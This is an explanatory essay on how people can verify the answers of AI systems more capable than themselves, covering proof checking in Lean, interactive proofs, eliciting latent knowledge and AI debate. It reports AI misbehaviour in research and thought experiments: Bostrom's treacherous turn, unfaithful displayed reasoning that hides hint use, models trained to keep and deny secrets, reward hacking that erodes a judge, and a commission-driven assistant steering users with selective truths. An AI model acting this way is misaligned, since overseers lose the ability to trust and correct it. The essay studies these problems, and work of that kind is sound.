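AI helped find the errors in both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, which raises the worry that machines will end up marking their own work. But people did more than approve the results. On SWE-bench Pro, engineers judged 249 problems broken, while the review led by AI agents judged 200 broken. Both reviews covered only the 286 problems that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither would have found a fault that the filter missed. When a machine's answer differs from the answer key, someone still has to judge which is right, and that gets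 harder as the questions approach the limit of what experts can follow.

### What an expert's objection is worth

An expert may not be able to solve a problem but may still feel that an answer to it looks wrong. Suppose that wrong answers look wrong to her 80% of the time and right answers 5% of the time. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, the chance that a suspicious answer really is wrong is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.80}{0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.25$$

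The same calculation for other machines gives these figures:

| Machine's error rate | Chance of error if the answer looks wrong | Chance of error if it looks right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 0.04% |
| 0.02% | 0.3% | 0.004% |

The expert is equally skilled in every row. She objects to 80% of the machine's errors and 5% of its right answers, so her objection always multiplies the odds of an error by 16. But as the machine improves, she has fewer errors to find, and a larger share of her objections are to right answers. When the machine errs in 0.2% of cases, about 97% of her objections are mistaken.

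Winkler and colleagues took up this problem because of one author's newborn daughter, Casey. She tested positive on an experimental blood test for rare metabolic disorders that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false alarms. Despite that record, the chance that Casey had the disorder was only about 5%, because it affected about one baby in 250,000 and the team's best estimate of the test's false-alarm rate was 1 in 14,000.

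Using the $3/n$ ceiling for the false-alarm rate would have lowered that chance to 1.8%. The ceiling is a cautious estimate of the test's accuracy, but using it could understate the risk to the child. Likewise, someone who assumes that an expert raises false objections at the highest plausible rate will be too quick to dismiss the expert's objections.

A companion paper, *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000), shows that false alarms matter far more than missed cases when the condition is rare. The same is true when an expert checks a machine that is rarely wrong. If she learned to spot every wrong answer from the machine that errs in 0.2% of cases, the chance that her objection was correct would rise only from 3% to 4%. If she instead halved her false objections, it would rise to 6%.

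Her two rates probably also get worse as machines improve. Developers tend to fix the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors look more like right answers. More of the right answers may also look strange, as move 37 did. If wrong answers looked wrong 40% of the time and right ones 10%, her objection would multiply the odds that the machine was wrong by only 4. If the machine erred 0.2% of the time, her objections would be correct less than 1% of the time.

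Her objection to a very good machine's answer can still be a good reason to check it, even though it is a poor reason to reject it. Among 100,000 answers from the machine with a 0.2% error rate, 200 are wrong. She would object to 5,150 answers, including 160 of the 200 wrong ones. Someone would have to review about 32 objections to find each error, which is worth doing for surgery but not for film recommendations.

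The chance that the machine with the 0.2% error rate is wrong rises to about 34% if two experts object independently and to 89% if three do, though experts with similar training are rarely that independent.

### Reasons beyond human understanding

An extreme reading of the table could be used to dismiss every objection to a machine's answers. If a machine is so much better than people that it may always have reasons they can't grasp, the fact that an answer looks wrong to them is no evidence that it is wrong. John Danaher discusses this kind of reasoning in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015).

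Sceptical theism is a reply to the argument that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. Critics of religion point to cases such as a deer that dies slowly and unseen in a forest fire. They argue that the suffering seems to serve no purpose and so probably has none. Sceptical theists deny that this follows, because humans know only a little about what is good and how events connect, so the suffering may have a purpose they can't see.

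Danaher finds the same reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some critics suggest testing a powerful machine in a closed environment and releasing it once it has behaved well for long enough. Bostrom answers that a hostile machine might behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he calls the treacherous turn. He won't infer that a machine is safe because it seems safe, whereas the theist applies the same doubt to things that seem bad.

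The theist's version protects an oracle, since it means that nothing the machine does can count against it. But someone who reasons this way should also accept Bostrom's version, under which nothing the machine does can count in its favour either, so she could no longer rely on the track record that made her trust it.

Critics of sceptical theism raise further objections. A person who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree should obviously help, but a sceptical theist seems unable to rule out that the suffering serves some greater good. Danaher also cites the philosopher Erik Wielenberg, who argues that a God with reasons beyond human understanding could have such reasons for lying. This objection is especially damaging to deference, because a person who defers to a machine has only its statements to rely on.

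Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument may be absurd, because it resembles doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow merely because past sunrises don't guarantee it. Or it may be sound, in which case people should be more alarmed than Bostrom is and consider stopping all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between these views. He originally suggested that an existing system such as IBM's Watson might already be hiding its abilities. Kaj Sotala objected that people know a lot about how such systems work, and Danaher conceded in a later summary, published by the technology-ethics think tank IEET, that his suggestion went too far. He still doubts that anyone would recognise when a machine began to deceive.

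Some predictions can be tested whatever the machine's reasons for making them, and this is the best reply to the oracle's defender. If the machine predicts an eclipse on Tuesday and there isn't one, the prediction was false. Even if the machine had an excellent purpose in making it, and so kept its reputation for wisdom, the false prediction would still be a reason not to believe what it says next.

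People can also test the defender's excuse, which implies that experts object to the machine's right answers as often as to its wrong ones. If so, an objection multiplies the odds of an error by 1, leaving them unchanged. Anyone with a set of settled cases can compare the share of wrong answers that drew an objection with the share of right answers that did. If the first share is closer to 16 times the second, the experts' objections are evidence of error.

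Appealing to a track record works only where a machine's claim implies something people can observe. Danaher notices the same limit when considering the benefits a superintelligence might bring. People can tell whether it is making their lives better now, but not whether relying on it will leave them better off in the long run.

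## Checking a conclusion by its proof or explanation

A machine's track record gives the odds that its next answer is right. A person can sometimes do better by checking the answer itself, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Someone who had only 8,051 and tried dividing it by each prime in turn would fail 22 times before getting to 83.

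Large numbers can be much harder to factor than their factors are to check. In 1876, Édouard Lucas proved that $2^{67}-1$, which has 21 digits, is not prime, but his method didn't find its factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903. According to a well-known story, he presented the result to the American Mathematical Society by silently multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard, and later said that finding the two numbers had taken him "three years of Sundays". His audience could check the multiplication without trusting him or knowing how he had found the factors.

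Computer scientists use the name *NP* for the yes-or-no questions that have this feature. A question $x$ belongs to NP if there is a quick checking program $V$ such that

$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff V(x, w) \text{ accepts for some short } w$$

Here $w$ is a piece of evidence called a certificate. "Quick" and "short" mean that the number of steps and the length of $w$ grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of $x$. If the question is whether 8,051 has a divisor between 2 and 90, then 83 is a certificate. Nobody knows whether every question in NP also has a quick way to find the answer. Most experts think not, but they also believed the related Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI claimed in October 2026 to have disproved that hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

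Under the definition, only "yes" answers are sure to have certificates. If a machine gives a delivery company a route shorter than 500 kilometres, the company can check it by adding up the distances. If the machine answers that no such route exists, or claims that a route is the shortest possible, there may be no short evidence to check.

### Questioning a stronger party

In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a weak checker can confirm much more by asking questions. They call the stronger party the *prover* and the weaker one, who checks its claim, the *verifier*. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave the standard example, which concerns graphs, meaning sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. With many dots, this can be very hard to decide. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are different:

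1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs and keeps the result secret.
2. She relabels its dots at random.
3. She shows the prover the scrambled graph and asks which of the two it came from.
4. If the prover is wrong, she rejects the claim. Otherwise she repeats the test.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the scrambled graph could equally well have come from either one, so the prover can only guess. Its chance of answering correctly in all 20 rounds is then $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier is nearly certain that the graphs differ, though she still can't point to a difference. She also can't convince anyone else by showing a recording, because she might have told the prover the results of the coin tosses.

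A colour-blind person can use a similar test to check a friend's claim that two balls differ in colour. He holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks her which is which. Twenty right answers would show that she can tell the balls apart, but she might be relying on a scratch rather than the colour, which is the kind of shortcut medical imaging programs learn. The graph test rules this out because the scrambling removes every difference except the one claimed.

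In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such conversations let a quick verifier check exactly those claims that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. The result, known as IP = PSPACE, covers claims that the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A full written strategy would need an answer to every possible reply by the opponent, so it could be far too long to read.

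Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. They turned hard questions into claims about enormous sums:

$$K = \sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

With 50 variables, the sum has more than a quadrillion terms. The prover sends a formula $g_1(x_1)$, which it claims is the sum over the other 49 variables. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = K$. She then picks a random number $r$ and asks the prover to justify the value $g_1(r)$, a claim about a sum with half as many terms. After 50 rounds, only one value of $g$ is left, which she computes herself.

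A prover that starts with a false $K$ has to send a false formula to pass the first check. Two different formulas of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so after a random $r$ is chosen, the prover almost always has to prove another false claim. With $n$ variables and $p$ possible values of $r$, its chance of passing every check is at most $nd/p$. For 50 variables, a degree of 3 and $10^{18}$ possible values, that chance is less than one in a quadrillion.

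So a verifier need not be anywhere near as capable as the prover. But the claim must have an exact statement, and she must be able to follow the protocol and keep her random choices to herself until she uses them. The theorem also allows the prover unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that any real machine could give the required answers. Most of what people ask machines has no exact statement. Nobody can write "this scan shows an early cancer" as a sum. (The proposal to have rival machines debate each other tries to carry the idea over to such questions.)

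### Proofs that nobody can read

Even in mathematics, where statements are exact, people have argued for decades about whether to accept proofs they can't read. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko held that a proof should be convincing, formalizable and surveyable, meaning that a person can check it. Nobody can check the computer's part of the four-colour proof by hand, so mathematicians believe the theorem partly because they believe the computer worked properly. That is an empirical belief, like the belief that a laboratory instrument is reliable.

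Tymoczko compared this with an imaginary Martian genius called Simon. Simon proves many results in the ordinary way, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write down. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" appeals to an authority in the same way, so whether it justifies a result depends on the grounds for trusting that authority.

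Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. He saw the computer as just another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long hand calculations also depend on empirical assumptions, such as that the person doing them made no slips. These replies are persuasive about what a proof is, but they don't answer Tymoczko's practical question, because a reader still needs a reason to believe the computer's check was sound.

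Review by human referees isn't always a better reason to trust a proof than a computer check. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that greengrocers' usual way of stacking oranges packs them as tightly as possible. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales then started a project to check every step by computer, which finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour theorem in 2005.

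### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Proof checkers are programs that carry out such checks, and Lean is now the most prominent. A large part of Lean expands the author's proof into tiny logical steps. A small part, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the ones before. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author, whether that is a professor or a language model.

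Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about any proof that someone calls "verified in Lean". Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile in Lean without errors? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

A severe test of this list came within days. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on all four points. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.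 Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, one of them in 28 minutes, according to Xataka.

The variety of checkers matters because Lean has had bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions, without giving details, one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of another famous conjecture. A bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in another that different people wrote in a different language, as in Hacking's argument about two microscopes.

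Lean can't be used to answer the first of Buzzard's questions, because it has no access to what people meant. According to Lean's reference manual, a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to the intended one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* notes that anyone can write a complicated statement unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and someone who forgets this may accidentally turn a hard conjecture into a trivial one.

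The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is one line of Mathlib that Alpöge didn't write. It took more work to check OpenAI's claim that one of its models had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns whether a theory used throughout particle physics makes mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

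### The Navier–Stokes proof

A machine often supplies two proofs, one in Lean and one in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI's best-known result shows why the first does not guarantee that the second is correct, though readers may assume it does. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The proof gives a fluid that starts at rest and, under an outside force, reaches infinite speed in a finite time.

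According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, and the official problem allows an outside force. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Under its rules, a proof must be in print for two years and generally accepted before the institute will consider a prize. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the 166-page proof was technically correct but had gained very little understanding from it.

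In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared those pages with the Lean code and found that the two don't match. In one place, four extra derivatives of a function are enough to control a certain quantity in the written proof, while the closest result in Lean requires five. In another, both the bound and the argument for it are different. The three argue that the code supports the theorem but leaves the written proof unchecked, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

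They also show how this can happen with a proof simple enough to follow. The expression $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, because it equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The team gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra returned a correct proof with the right factors. A student who had written the false proof and saw only that the Lean code compiled would have thought her own working was sound.

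Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result concerns the worst case, and people can still compare a particular lemma with its formal version, as the team did. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So there is good reason to believe the theorem, but the paper needs refereeing like any other.

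On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that they didn't release, so nobody outside the team can fully check the result yet.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October. They fall into 372 families, since some give alternative proofs or consequences of the same result. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure at the end of November. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results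 had no machine check.

The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

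Nobody has reported refereeing all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't establish that the error rate is low. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the group didn't endorse the proofs.

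The collection's formalised results therefore deserve a good deal of confidence once someone has confirmed their statements. The others are long arguments from a source with an unknown error rate, and experts can carefully review only a few at a time. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results OpenAI released in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

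Checking a proof also doesn't give anyone an understanding of it. Alpöge has admitted that he isn't yet expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release such a proof. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, arguing that mathematicians can now start working out why the hypothesis is true. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports both views and adds that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean.

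### Whether displayed reasoning is the real reasoning

In those fields a machine can still explain its answer in words. The explanation could help by giving the reader an argument she can check for herself. It then doesn't matter whether the machine used that argument, just as nobody needs to know how Claude came up with a Lean proof to check it. The explanation could also reveal what the answer really depended on, such as a shortcut, but only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it describes how the machine actually reached the answer.

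A model's explanation of its answer can be unfaithful even in simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method schools teach, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That explanation proves that the answer is 95, but it misdescribes how the model got it.

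Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often a model's displayed reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was usually longer than reasoning that included it.

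In the mirage experiments, Asadi and colleagues found that when models answered medical questions correctly without a picture, their reasoning often didn't mention the clues in the wording that had presumably helped them. Instead it described a picture that would have justified the answer. A doctor would read about a finding on the scan and a diagnosis that followed from it, and could detect the problem only by looking at the scan or noticing that there wasn't one.

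Displayed reasoning can still be informative despite these results. A model can use a hint that gives away the answer without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the research organisation METR used clues hard enough that models generally had to work through them in writing to benefit. The working then nearly always appeared in the displayed reasoning. In the same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly distinguished reasoning that a model needs to reach an answer from reasoning that only rationalises one. The written steps are thus a better guide on problems the model can't solve without them. However, the models in these studies are more than a year old, and a reader usually can't tell which kind of reasoning she is reading.

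### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

An unfaithful explanation could still help a reader notice that an answer is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this with people who judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice, with or without reasons. The reasons made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and led to no better decisions than a confidence score alone.

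In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found much the same for language models. In one experiment, explanations also made people rate answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. Visible inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers. The team suggests that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Displayed reasoning also gives the impression of a mind at work, which is a different effect, though the two probably reinforce each other.

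Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people which exit of a maze they could reach from the start. An AI system suggested an exit, sometimes with a highlighted route. In easy mazes the route made little difference, because people could find the way themselves. In hard mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall somewhere, and spotting that takes much less effort than solving the maze.

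The highlighted route is a certificate in the sense used for NP. *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the machine's advice. This explains most of the disappointing results. A program can highlight the words that made it classify a review as positive, but the reader still has to judge the review herself, so the highlighting saves her no work. A list of the 40 texture measurements behind REDMOD's risk score would help a radiologist even less, because she can't tell from them whether the patient has cancer.

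Developers can train models to give explanations that people find easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they rewarded a model only for right answers, people with limited time became worse at judging its solutions. They then trained the model both to write correct solutions that a much weaker model could verify and to write wrong ones that would fool the weaker model. People got better at judging the solutions meant to be correct, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when rewarded only for right answers. Developers may therefore have to accept lower accuracy to get a model whose mistakes people can find.

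## When a machine may not say what it knows

Clearer solutions help people find mistakes in what a model writes. But a model can also write something different from what it has worked out, and then its superior senses, memory and reasoning are no reason to believe it.

Suppose a machine works out the right answer to 95% of yes-or-no questions, but on 30% of them it states the opposite of what it has worked out. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the share of its statements that are true is

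$$0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.68$$

A machine that almost always works out the right answer but reports it only 70% of the time is slightly less reliable than a person who is right 70% of the time. More evidence or better reasoning would hardly help, because even if the machine worked out every answer correctly, only 70% of its statements would be true. A track record would reveal the problem, because it measures how often the machine's statements are true, but only if the machine also misreports on questions that people can check.

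### The truthful prosecutor

A true report can leave the person who hears it no better off. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the evidence makes guilt at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully.

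If he doesn't investigate, the judge convicts nobody. If he finds out exactly who is guilty, she convicts 30%. He does best with an investigation that gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Then

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones get the incriminating result, and the judge convicts all 60. No investigation could produce more convictions. The judge's probabilities of guilt must average 30% over all 100 defendants, so if the probability is exactly 50% for 60 of them, it must be zero for the other 40.

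The judge isn't deceived, because she knows how the investigation works and that half the people she convicts are innocent. The evidence is also calibrated, since exactly half of the defendants given a 50% chance of guilt are guilty. But it doesn't improve her decisions. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she is still right about 70, correctly convicting 30 and correctly acquitting 40.

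She would do better by demanding stronger evidence. If the prosecutor expected her to convict only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, his best investigation would lead her to convict about 33 of every 100 defendants, 30 of them correctly, and she would be right about 97 of the 100. But this depends on her knowing how he designed the investigation. Someone who asks a language model for advice seldom knows which documents it searched for and which it passed over. A shopping assistant that earns its developer a commission could run only the comparisons most likely to end in a sale and report them all accurately.

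### The diamond in the vault

The prosecutor at least reports what he finds. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to make sure that a machine does the same when nobody can check. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Their main example is a vault that holds a diamond:

1. An AI system controls the vault's defences. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
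2. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, and carries them out.
3. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. Some might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show an old picture, and the footage would look fine.
4. To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering.

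The predictor "knows" that the diamond has gone in the sense that the information is in its calculations and affects its predictions, whether or not it has a mind. The team calls the problem of extracting such information *eliciting latent knowledge*.

The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

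Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. They agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief swaps the diamond undetectably, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who label the training cases make any mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

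### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for any plausible situation in which it would fail. More cameras would help against simple tampering, but a capable enough system might find a plan that fooled them all.

Another proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the cases herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover, and she exploits one. If the observers don't think of that flaw, a reporter that imitates them will get the case wrong and be penalized. But a reporter could still avoid the penalty by imitating a person thorough enough to check all hundred. That reporter would mislead people only when the system exploited something outside human understanding, such as an effect in the camera's transistors that no physicist had noticed.

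People could also use AI assistants to extend their own understanding until it matched the machine's. But training may produce accurate predictions with far fewer resources than science needs to produce explanations. A program that predicts how proteins fold, for instance, may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. As a last resort, a computer could search for whatever picture of the world predicts best, and people could adopt it. If that picture included nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", though, people couldn't use it to say whether the diamond was safe.

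These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not that it would fail in a real system. The team even finds it plausible that training on simple cases would produce a direct translator, since the predictor has already interpreted the scene. It sets such a high standard because methods that work on today's systems might stop working, with little warning, soon after machines overtake people.

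### What feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this worry into a theorem. They distinguish three answers that a machine could give to a question about some fact $Y$:

- The *truthful* answer is the actual value of $Y$.
- The *honest* answer is the value that is most probable according to the machine's own model of the world, given what it observes.
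- The *evaluation simulator's* answer is the value that the evaluator would consider most probable, given what the evaluator observes.

They first prove that honest answers are always true if the machine is capable enough and observes enough. Even so, developers may not get an honest machine by rewarding true answers wherever they know them. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every machine that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions is an evaluation simulator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the result may still be an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would go wrong in other conditions.

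Suppose engineers label pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label in the training set is right. A model that predicts whether the code works and a model that predicts what an engineer would say will get the same training score. They differ only on faults too subtle for engineers to notice, which are the ones people would want the machine to point out.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely this outcome is, and it covers only training methods that don't favour one machine over another when both perform equally well. Real training methods probably do, because they find some solutions more easily than others, but nobody knows whether they favour honest machines or simulators. The theorem also understates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that people and the machine divide up the world in the same way.

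Examining a machine's internal activity might also help tell the two apart. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) lists evidence that this activity contains relevant information. Models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers can predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true even when the model's text is misleading.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep secrets so that they could practise uncovering them. One model, for example, learned to write replies that suited a female user but to deny knowing the user's sex. Another language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. The technique that worked best was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue. This is encouraging, but the vault is a harder problem, because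 here the researchers had planted the secrets and could tell whether the auditor had guessed right.

Other researchers try to avoid human mistakes by training models without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this can match or exceed training on human labels, both on tasks with clear answers and on vaguer ones. It also mentions an objection by Farquhar and colleagues to such methods, some of which search inside a model for logically consistent judgments. These methods often fail to find what the model knows, because other prominent features also pass the consistency test. A typical person's opinions would be fairly consistent too, so the search could find a human simulator instead.

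*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes that developers train a model under evaluators of varying quality, indicate the quality each time, and later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This is ingenious, but no ideal evaluator would take part in the training, so nobody could check whether the model had extended the pattern correctly.

### Training on approval

The vault is imaginary, but developers do train language models on approval. If nobody has the right answers, a developer can have a person or another model judge each answer, then reward the ones the judge accepts. The trained model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

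In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. They had the right answers but used them only for measurement. The model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer without the answers would have seen only the rising approval.

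The judge in this experiment was a machine, and people have different weaknesses. But Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can also reward convincing but factually flawed answers. The training makes people worse at spotting the model's errors, so their confidence in an answer becomes a weaker sign that it is correct, just as the model seems to improve.

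### Better than champions at persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders. 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In most experiments, they rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the policies, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching, which included practice against the AI, narrowed the gap, but the coached debaters matched the AI only when the team made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

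The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Thirteen groups are too few to show much on their own, but listeners also seemed largely unable to spot false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

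The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers. In an experiment in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI increased donations by about 21p per person and the fundraisers by about 7p. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The AI's effect on people's opinions of a policy had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when the team contacted them again, typically ten months after they had discussed it.

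The participants were paid volunteers in text chats with strangers, so the gap might be different elsewhere. The experiments show that being persuaded by a machine is weak evidence that it is right, though they don't show that a machine can argue for a falsehood as well as for a truth. But each listener heard only one side, and a second machine could have pointed out which claims were false.

### How debate works

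Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could use one machine to check another in this way. In its usual form, *debate* goes like this:

1. Two equally capable machines, often copies of one model, take opposite sides on a question.
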